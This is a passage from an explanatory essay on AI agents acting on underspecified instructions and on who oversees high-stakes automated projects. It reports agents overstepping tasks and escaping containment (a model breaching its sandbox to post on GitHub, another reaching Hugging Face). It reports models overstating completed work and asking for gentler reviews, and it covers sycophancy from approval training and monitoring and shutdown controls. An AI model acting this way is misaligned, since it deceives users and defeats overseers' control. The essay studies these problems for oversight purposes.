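The UnderSpecBench benchmark covers 69 kinds of task in running and releasing software, each based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. Each task has 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay on a small test system or spread through a shared, live one. The agents worked in sealed containers and could act without asking for approval.

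The five combinations of model and harness acted in about 48 to 83 percent of runs. In 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs where they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed. The abstract presents that range as a share of all runs, but the actual share of all runs was 27.0 to 46.3 percent, which is still a bad result.

Naming the target exactly helped most. When the prompt identified one particular object, 67.9 percent of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary. When it used a phrase that could fit several objects, such as "the old one", the share fell to 8.6 percent. Vague wording about the action had a smaller effect, reducing the share from 50.9 to 29.4 percent.

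The most worrying finding is that the agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a live system (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5 percent). A subordinate should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm.

The scoring may overcount oversteps because it accepts only one correct action for each task, so an agent that found a reasonable alternative could fail. A real engineer would also know things about the company that the containers left out. Two of the three models were small models from late 2025, so the rates may not apply to the strongest agents now in use. But agents still overstepped many times when the target was clearly named, which suggests that vague instructions weren't the only problem.

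Companies could make agents ask permission before each action. Ji and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of permission requests. Many of those actions may have been fine, but someone who clicks "yes" all day can miss a bad request, just as an air traffic controller who hears hundreds of correct readbacks can miss an incorrect one.

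### Well-sourced answers to another question

A bad guess is harder to notice when the agent writes a long report than when it deletes something. *Deep research agents* search the web and write answers with references. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how three such agents handle incomplete questions.

They first studied what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used one of the agents for two weeks and rewrote their questions when the answers disappointed them. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. This was most often the scope, such as a time period or a place (45 percent of cases), followed by technical terms (37 percent) and preferences about the answer (33 percent). Some questions lacked more than one of these.

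Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks and scored each answer against the original question. In one benchmark, removing all three kinds of detail lowered the agents' scores by 60 to 65 percent. In the other two, scores fell by about 26 to 53 percent. But the share of references that supported the claims attached to them did not change significantly. (They could check this for only two of the agents.)

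The answers were therefore about as well sourced as before, but they answered a different question, so anyone who checked the references would have found nothing obviously wrong. In one example, the user wanted to know about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, the agent wrote mainly about people coughing up blood, and its score halved.

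As in AM-Bench, the agents lost marks for failing to guess something they could not know for certain. A better response would have been to notice that the question was broad and say so. When all the details were missing, the agents showed no sign of noticing in 48 to 93 percent of runs, depending on the agent and benchmark.

The agents probably filled the gaps from what they had learned in training. Wen and colleagues checked whether the words in each search came from the user's question, earlier searches or documents the agent had already found. When the question was incomplete, more of the words came from none of these. This evidence is indirect, because a word without a visible source could be a harmless synonym, but it fits the tonsil example, where the agent seems to have fallen back on more familiar uses of the drug.

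An agent can sometimes find the missing information by looking around before it acts. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 invented situations on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's earphones so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud, but doesn't mention the sound settings. A good agent checks those settings, finds that the left and right channels are separate and the balance is far to one side, and then combines the channels and centres the balance.

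The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the situations, and the worst did so in 4.9 percent. The agents weren't allowed to ask the user anything. GPT-5.2-pro met about 73 percent of the individual requirements, so it often got most of a job right and missed one detail. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a situation only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. This removed the easy cases, so the figures don't estimate how often the models fail on an ordinary phone.

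How the agents failed is more informative than their scores. They often acted on what they could see at the start without checking the calendar or the current settings. They also turned on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on. Extra time to think raised two models' scores by about 1.5 points and didn't help the others. That makes sense if the agents failed because they hadn't looked, since an agent can't work out the current sound settings by thinking harder.

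### Which gaps make an agent ask

In AM-Bench, agents asked the user a question in 31.8 percent of runs with no goal but only 4.9 percent of runs with no constraints. An agent soon gets stuck without a goal, but it can keep working when a prohibition is missing, so it has no reason to stop.

Huang and colleagues never replied to the agents' questions, so a run usually counted as unfinished if the agent stopped to ask. To estimate what replies would have achieved, they replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same agent's average result on the same task with full instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when constraints were missing. The second increase was small because agents asked questions in only 4.9 percent of the runs with missing constraints. By this estimate, those that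 included a question would have succeeded 64.8 percent of the time.

UnderSpecBench shows a similar pattern. Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, because they could see several candidates and ask which one the user meant. A warning sign that the system was live didn't give them an obvious question to ask.

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software around it. In AM-Bench, agents asked questions in 26.6 percent of the incomplete runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in its maker's own harness but 10.5 percent in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that the maker's harness gives the model an explicit way to ask the user, which other developers could easily copy.

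Questions take up the user's time, so Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to choose them well. They define a question's value as how much its answer would improve the best result the assistant can expect. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, a question about the table is probably worth more than one about the food.

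The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request to a small model, Qwen3-8B. A second AI, which had the full description, played the user and answered only what the model asked. The researchers rewarded the model for the share of hidden details that ended up in its final description.

Training made the model much better at asking about hidden details but no better at guessing them. When it could ask one question per detail, it recovered 78.2 percent of the details, up from 27.7 percent before training. When it could ask none, it recovered 13.6 percent, compared with 14.8 percent before training.

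It also worked with people. In a study, 76 participants each tried to reproduce a photograph by writing a request and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, finished in about seven minutes instead of nine, and got pictures closer to the original. But the questions were about 21 words longer on average.

When the researchers let the model decide how many questions to ask the simulated user, it generally asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 points less. They tested only one small model on one kind of task, in which people could look at the photograph whenever they wanted and always knew the right answer.

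*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers about systems that people use together with AI and distinguishes three kinds of gap in a request. The user may not care about a detail, may have a preference but not have stated it, or may not have decided yet. Asking works well when the user has an unstated preference, but it wastes time when the user doesn't care. The museum director hadn't decided whether an unpaid volunteer is an "active" donor, so an agent that asked her would make her decide that for the first time. It might do better to show her the list with and without unpaid volunteers.

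### How training on approval produces flattery

An AI can also fill gaps with whatever the user seems to want to hear. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, and one cause is how developers train models. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the AI so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

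Problems arise when the raters can't tell which answer is right. Suppose a user believes something false, and one answer politely agrees while the other corrects the mistake. Raters who check the facts always choose the correction, but those who don't check choose the agreeable answer 70 percent of the time. If 20 percent of them check, the correction wins 44 percent of comparisons (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) and the agreeable answer wins 56 percent.

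Training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. In the standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the flattering answer by (0.56 ÷ 0.44)^(1/β), where β is a setting that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the model originally gave each answer half the time, it flatters the user 92 percent of the time after training. If 40 percent of raters had checked the facts, the correction would have won 58 percent of comparisons, and the model would have flattered the user only 4 percent of the time.

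These numbers are invented, but something similar happened in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it agreed with users and praised them too much. The company later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

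Agents that carry out long tasks can flatter a user by reporting that everything went well. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws mostly on work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In the researcher's experience, these models often oversold their work, played down problems and said they had finished when they hadn't. When given a small project to reproduce a published paper and run some further tests, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it.

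The researcher thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader can't easily tell whether the work is complete, a model can score as well by making it look complete as by completing it. The researcher doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging anything or pursuing a consistent hidden goal.

This is one researcher's experience with unusually difficult tasks and little supervision, and the models are no longer the latest. The researcher saw improvement from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and gave a 70 percent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on similar work, but expected it to persist on tasks that even experts find hard to check.

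### How far an AI is like a yes-man

In Prendergast's model of yes-men, the boss can compare a report only with her own opinion. A rater who can't check an answer is in the same position, so both end up rewarding agreement.

The museum assistant slants his report because he expects a bonus from this particular director. A model, by contrast, was rewarded during training, usually by people who will never meet the user, and it gains nothing by pleasing the person typing today. The user therefore can't remove the incentive, so the developer has to change the training.

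It's also less clear that the model has an honest opinion that differs from what it reports. The assistant knows that his research supports £10 when he reports £15, while a flattering model might have no comparable figure of its own. There are signs that it sometimes does, though. The Redwood researcher found that a model that had just claimed to be finished would typically admit it wasn't when asked, "did you complete the full instructions?" Asking this takes little enough effort that users can do it every time.

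A boss can reduce flattery by keeping her opinion to herself, and a user can try the same with an AI model. Asking "What ticket price would raise the most money?" gives the model less to agree with than asking "I think £20 is right, don't you?"

A second opinion from another copy of the same model is less useful than one from another employee, because the copies have had the same training, while employees may have different interests and habits. Redwood Research describes using separate copies as reviewers, which helped in straightforward cases. In harder cases, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewers, even when their instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. When an agent chose the reviewer's instructions, it sometimes asked for a much gentler review.

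### What developers tell their models to do

Developers now publish rules for how their models should read a request. Anthropic has written a document for Claude that it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, the company asks Claude to interpret what its "principals" want "neither too literally nor too liberally". These principals are Anthropic, the companies that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. For example, if a user asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. It should also respect standards the user hasn't mentioned, such as keeping to the programming language the user is already using, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

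The constitution says that stopping to wait for an answer can waste a lot of time when Claude is working alone on a long task. It suggests that Claude ask its question and keep working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It also says that a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

The constitution also covers flattery. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, told the news site Axios, "It's actually OK ... to say something that's hard to hear." Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) contrasts the constitution with an earlier version that relied more on explicit principles and less on judging each situation.

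OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. As revised in 2025, it says models should consider the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording. When a request is unclear, a model can make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When it is acting as an agent and the user's wishes are unclear, it should lean towards caution and avoid irreversible harm. It should also avoid sycophancy and stay within the scope of action it has agreed with the user.

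The two companies' advice is similar, and most of it would suit a human assistant, but training doesn't guarantee that the models will follow it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that, during tests and internal use, Claude had taken actions nobody intended. The AM-Bench results also suggest a weakness in telling a model to ask when it is unsure, because an agent that doesn't know about a constraint may not be unsure.

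### Do what I mean, and check

Some people want to make this kind of caution an AI's central goal. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues that developers should build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do) to "do what I mean and check", instead of trying to give it human values and letting it act on them.

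An AI agent filling in what the user left out should act like a good employee, who tries to work out what her boss meant by what he said but doesn't act on her guesses about what he wants deep down. The first time he asks her to prepare a set of reports, she confirms which reports she will prepare, where she will get the information and when she will finish. Even if she feels certain that he needs a holiday, she doesn't clear his diary without asking.

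An agent that cares only about what a request meant would have much less reason to override it than one that knows, or thinks it knows, its user's deeper wishes. This would rule out many cases where an agent substitutes its own guess for the request. It would also let people correct the system as they learn more, so they wouldn't have to get its goals exactly right at the start.

The essay estimates that current language models understand what people mean more than 90 percent of the time, but offers no evidence for the figure. Even at 90 percent, a project that depends on ten separate instructions would have about a 35 percent chance of getting them all right (0.9 to the tenth power), assuming the mistakes are independent. The project would therefore rely heavily on checking to catch misunderstandings.

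The essay acknowledges other problems with the proposal. A very capable AI might take "follow instructions" to an extreme, for example by seizing power so that nothing could stop it carrying out future orders. If the AI was already deceptive, its answers about its intentions would be worthless. An AI that does what its user means will also do so for a vicious user. Checking with users might help a little when they would rather not spell out what they want. Köbis and colleagues found that people were much more willing to cheat by setting a vague goal for a machine than by writing down each lie, and an agent that asked "Do you want me to misreport this?" would remove that vagueness.

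For the agents people use today, the main difficulty is deciding when to check with the user. An agent that asks only when it is unsure will miss the gaps it doesn't notice, and one that asks at every step will teach its user to click "yes" without reading. It would be safer to decide by the type of action. Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system could block mass deletions and changes to live systems until someone confirms them, even if the agent is sure it has understood. The confirmation should also show exactly what will change. The museum director has a better chance of noticing the mistake if the prompt reads "Delete 4,312 donor records, including 37 with gifts last week?" instead of "Allow this action?"

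## Who should set and oversee the objectives of a high-stakes automated project

When a museum director asks an automated system to update her donor list, it may show a prompt that reads "Delete 4,312 donor records?" The prompt protects the museum only if the person reading it knows what the records are for and feels able to click "no". The director meets both conditions because she chose the goal, wrote the request and owns the list. In a large automated project, different people do these jobs, and the person answering the prompt may never have met the person who wanted the work done.

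A high-stakes automated project involves four jobs: choosing the objective, turning it into a precise specification of what the system must do, comparing the result with the original intention, and stopping the work if necessary. Each job needs a person with the knowledge and authority to do it and the freedom to say no.

Suppose the hospital puts an AI agent, instead of a programmer, in charge of its dosing alarms. The head of pharmacy still wants to remove only the duplicate alarms.

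| Job | Who knows enough | Who has the authority | Who is free to say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | Nurses and pharmacists who hear the alarms all day | The head of pharmacy | The head, unless she has already promised her managers a figure |
| Writing the specification | A pharmacist and a programmer together | Often the agent, because nobody else wrote one | A programmer who can afford to miss the deadline |
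| Checking the result | Somebody who has asked the head what she meant | Often whoever did the work | Somebody who gains nothing from fewer alarms |
| Stopping the work | The night nurse who sees a dangerous dose go through | The hospital's chief executive | Nobody on the ward, unless a rule protects them |

An organisation chart shows only who has authority over an automated system. In a hospital, the night nurse will probably notice any harm first, but she has the least power to switch the system off.

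### Misunderstood requirements in spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers have good records of what goes wrong when people turn intentions into specifications. In 1993 Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory analysed software errors that testers had found in the Voyager probes and the Galileo Jupiter orbiter. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog's summary of the study, Lutz classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

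Some of the software faults on Voyager and Galileo were interface faults, in how the software exchanged information with the rest of the system, and others were functional faults, in what the software did. About half of the functional faults (52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo) were behavioural, meaning the software ran but did the wrong thing. Lutz then traced the faults to human mistakes. The safety-related errors came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

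The errors were found in the last stages of testing, when engineers put the parts together. Programmers had already tested the parts separately and had presumably fixed many ordinary coding slips, so misunderstandings probably make up a smaller share of all errors than of those found late. But the earlier tests had missed the misunderstandings, as one would expect if those tests compared the code with an incorrect specification. Testers caught them before launch, so the study is also evidence that late checks work.

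In a similar account published by NASA (2013), a later spacecraft team traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of requirements or of how parts should fit together, rather than to coding errors. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, describe engineers still discovering requirements after a system has gone into use. Whoever owns the specification therefore has to stay reachable after signing it off.

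The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 shows how an assumption can pass between two competent teams. Lockheed Martin's ground software calculated the small pushes from the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds. JPL's navigators read the figures as newton-seconds, which made each push look less than a quarter of its real size. The error built up over the flight, and the spacecraft reached Mars about 170 km too low to enter its planned orbit.

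An interface specification gave the right units, but developers had not used it properly in this software, according to the accident board's findings quoted in Dr. Dobb's. Apparently nobody had run an end-to-end test, which would have fed one team's real output into the other team's program. Each team could check its own half and find nothing wrong. The navigators noticed that their figures didn't fit together, but they raised this mostly in emails and conversations instead of through the formal process for reporting problems, and nobody traced the cause in time.

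NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander ten weeks later. Before the landing, engineers had identified a false signal from the landing sensors as one way it could fail. The safety team asked about this risk and accepted the contractor's description of the software's design and testing, much as the museum director accepted "done". The board later wrote that the software "did not behave in the manner intended".

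Nancy Leveson of MIT studied several spacecraft accidents involving software and found similar problems in all of them, including complacency about software, poor or missing specifications, and information that didn't reach the people who needed it. Responsibility and authority were also spread across too many people. An apparent remedy for this is to put one person in charge.

### An expert in charge

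Each handover is another chance to misread an intention, as in the army's chain of command. An expert who both chooses the objective and writes the specification removes at least one handover. She can also recognise a result that meets the specification but doesn't achieve what she intended.

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets out what a project to build artificial general intelligence would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote it in 2017, and MIRI released it almost unedited five years later. In 2017, MIRI summarized the criteria as strong security, the ability to keep discoveries secret, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, enough resources, and a heavy priority on alignment, which means making the AI do what people intend. MIRI did not believe any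 existing project met all of them.

These criteria don't require one person to decide everything, but they do require the people in command to understand a great deal. A comment on the essay's page suggests that such people are rare. In it, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, quotes MIRI's announcement of its Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI was looking for leaders who could grasp the heart of one of Yudkowsky's ideas and develop it without "constant interaction and course-correction". Yudkowsky didn't write the phrase himself; the announcement refers to "Eliezer" in the third person.

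An expert also knows which parts of a project need close control. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky explained that one part of an AI system could produce mathematical proofs by any method, provided it couldn't break out of its container, because people can check a proof no matter how it was produced. He was much more nervous about parts that choose actions or rewrite the system. A manager without technical knowledge might supervise both kinds of parts equally, or focus on whichever is easier to understand.

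Yudkowsky also had little hope that bringing safety research to a careless project near its end would make its AI safe. He thought the builders had to be very concerned about safety from the start. Two others in the conversation were less sure. Jacob Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people did in advance, the later a project could add the results. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, doubted that every component needed such care. If they were right, the person who chooses the objective could rely more on other people's expertise.

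An expert leader may be the only person able to recognise her own mistakes. Recruiting people who never need correcting can make this worse. A recruit who always agrees with her may understand the idea or may be a yes-man. She will find both equally pleasant to work with, but asking a few "what if" questions would help her tell them apart.

She may also be self-serving, or become so. MIRI hoped that a careful project would use a limited AI to stop anyone from destroying the world with a more dangerous one, giving humanity time to consider larger questions. Mitchell Porter, a commenter on the essay, objected that this would require flawed people to hold superhuman power for a long period "without screwing things up". He preferred to work out a safe goal in advance and publish it, so that whoever built the AI first would know what goal to give it.

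Bensinger replied that early systems were bound to have bugs, and that rushing to fix humanity's long-run future would be catastrophic. MIRI's plan therefore sensibly gives the leader a modest objective. But this doesn't resolve Porter's worry, because somebody still has to decide when the careful period ends, and nobody outside the project would be strong enough to overrule them.

### Limits that nobody writes down

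A modest objective can still be hard to specify. One of MIRI's examples is an AI that puts two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that the hard part is doing it without "undesirable side effects", because that phrase covers so much. John Wentworth gave the example of a machine that builds microscopic devices inside a one-metre cube and ignores everything outside it, but could still release enormous amounts of waste heat.

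An expert on strawberries has no special knowledge of the other things people want to protect. Similarly, the museum director understood her mailing perfectly but forgot the auditors.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the objective that developers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. Both have gaps, because people can't foresee everything or always measure what they care about. Drawing on legal scholarship, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that law and custom supply many of a contract's missing terms.

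"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that has to carry boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path and the robot earns reward only for moving boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round the vase, even though his contract doesn't mention vases, because he knows what his employer, his colleagues and a court would think of him if he broke it. The paper calls for researchers to build AI that can work out implied terms in a similar way.

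This suggests that people who know the surroundings as well as the task should help write the specification. At the museum, that would be the person who deals with the auditors, and at the hospital it would be a ward nurse. This works less well for a new technology, because there is little custom to draw on for situations nobody has been in. OpenAI recently set 10,000 AI agents to work on a single mathematical problem, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). No court or profession has long experience of judging what such a group may do.

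People also follow custom partly because they fear what will happen if they don't. A worker may refuse an order that breaks custom because he could lose his job or reputation by obeying it. An AI agent that has learned the same customs doesn't have the same things to lose.

### Staff who can refuse

Sharing authority protects a project against a leader who is wrong or self-serving. Suppose a harmful plan needs the help of five senior people, and each independently has a 40 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses, which is enough to stop the plan, is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent. If a majority had to refuse, the chance of stopping it would be only 32 percent.

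Letting any one of the five refuse a plan also means that some good plans will be blocked. If each person has a 5 percent chance of refusing a good plan, at least one of them will block about 23 percent of good plans. That is acceptable when a needless stop wastes a day, as with the sailor who halts flights on an aircraft carrier, but not when a delay would harm people.

Suppose the leader replaces three of the five with AI agents that always comply. The chance that at least one refuses falls from 92 to 64 percent, and if she replaces all five it falls to zero. This is a realistic worry, since people in the die-rolling experiments refused to cheat far more often than GPT-4 did. A leader who needs nobody's help also has less reason to explain herself, so she no longer hears the questions that staff ask when an order puzzles them.

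Illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it is concerned that replacing these people with AI could remove an important check. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as some of those people would have.

An AI's refusals may be a weaker check than they seem. If five agents are copies of one model and always decide alike, and one has a 40 percent chance of refusing, the chance that any of them refuses is still 40 percent. The company that trains a model can also train it to comply, whereas a manager can't change an employee's conscience. So refusals protect much better against an ordinary user than against whoever controls the training.

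Human dissent has problems too. The 92 percent figure assumes that the five people decide independently, but they may wait to see what the others do, or assume that somebody else has checked. Leveson's accident reports describe the second problem. It helps to make one named person responsible for keeping the specification correct, while letting many people stop the work. The Mars navigators needed someone like that to take their doubts to, and permission to insist on an answer before the spacecraft arrived.

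### Reviewers from outside

Employees who object still depend on the project for their pay and promotion. An outside reviewer can have a different employer and doesn't have to work with the leader the next day. The reviewer may also ask about things that everyone inside has stopped noticing.

But outsiders know less, and they often start from documents the project gives them. Lorraine Prokop of NASA cites an experiment by Brilliant and colleagues in which programmers wrote several versions of a program from the same specification. More than one version failed on the same case substantially more often than chance would predict. People working separately can make the same mistakes if they start from the same documents.

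Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of serious errors. If their misses were independent, 4 percent of these errors would get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses instead came from a misunderstanding in the specification they both read, about 11 percent would get past both, and adding a third such reviewer would lower this only to about 10 percent. It would help more if one reviewer asked the people who wanted the project what they hoped for before reading the engineers' specification.

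Outsiders with proper access can be useful after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 a research model escaped OpenAI's containment and got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research each published a report on the incident. A reviewer investigating a known failure at least knows what to look for, unlike someone auditing a project that appears to have succeeded.

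### OpenAI's reviews

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the company's models, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The advisory group probably has the most relevant knowledge, but the leaders have the authority. The group's members are themselves OpenAI leaders, so how freely they can object may depend on how their colleagues react.

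OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or withhold the model.

These reviews can find a dangerous ability, a weak container or a missing safeguard if somebody has thought of a test for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed. Staff told one model to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the rules of a public contest called for entrants to post on the website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its container, then posted on GitHub.

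The limit had been stated in this case, but the model had two sets of instructions from different sources and followed the wrong one. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, much as Lutz and Mikulski found about spacecraft. The company paused staff access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of a model's actions, because each step could look acceptable even when the sequence didn't.

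OpenAI also wants developers to write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky a system is. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. A good safety case might have saved the Mars Climate Orbiter, because its writers would have had to state that both teams used the same units and show how they knew. However, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI. A safety case also can't include an assumption nobody realises they are making. And an AI system could be safe by every argument in its safety case while pursuing an objective that few people outside the company would have chosen.

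OpenAI has made stopping the work much faster, at least once somebody gives the order. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a flaw in its environment to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only about two and a half hours after that, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI's November document describes a central control room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The halt works even if individual researchers haven't built a stop function into their programs, and output also stops if the control room fails.

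Even if that control had existed in September, it could have saved time only after somebody decided to use it. If the person who first looked at the alert had to find a manager, and the manager had to judge whether to stop an expensive training run, most of the delay would have remained. OpenAI has reduced this problem by stopping work automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. An automatic rule is harder to write for a model that stays inside its container but works on the wrong goal.

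### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has divided control over the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The founders, including Dario Amodei, still lead the company.

This arrangement combines expert leaders with a check on them. The founders understand the technology, and a board that shareholders don't control can resist pressure to cut safety work for profit. The trustees have less to gain from a high share price, and they can replace directors if the founders go wrong. This probably protects against greed better than a normal company's structure does.

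Trustees can notice a change of strategy or a broken public promise, but they are much less suited to finding a misunderstanding. They would hear about a badly specified training objective only if someone inside the company recognised it and told the board. They have formal authority over who sits on the board, but unless they have good information, much of the real authority will stay with the people who run the company.

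The trust's power isn't guaranteed to last either, because its rules can be amended. And if the trustees and founders agreed on a mistaken objective, the trust would not be a check on it.

### The six companies' auditors

In September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The committee receives reports from the teams and the auditors, which should make it harder for a chief executive to soften bad news before it reaches the committee.

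The companies agreed on dates in December:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor, and announced a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls in place, and aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors may therefore start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. They could use the time to learn how each company works or to criticise the drafts. But they have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January.

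The companies also choose their auditors, and the accord creates no legal duty to act on the auditors' findings. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor who hopes to keep a client has some reason to lean towards the client's opinion, as the museum assistant did with his ticket price. OpenAI has said it wants mandatory national rules, and it supports a California bill on standards for AI auditors. Such rules could make auditors less dependent on their clients if they let someone other than the company appoint or dismiss the auditors.

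Even a completely independent auditor may be asked the wrong question. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have auditors assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. Such an audit can expose a model that breaks into other computers or a control that was documented but never implemented, but not designers who misunderstood what their leaders wanted or leaders who wanted something harmful.

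In the hospital, the programmer intended to raise the threshold for every alarm, and the system did that. An auditor who compared the system with the programmer's intention would have passed it. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to ask the head of pharmacy which alarms she had wanted to keep, and then look for them in the logs. To find out whether her goal was sensible, the auditor would also have to talk to the nurses and patients who depend on the alarms.
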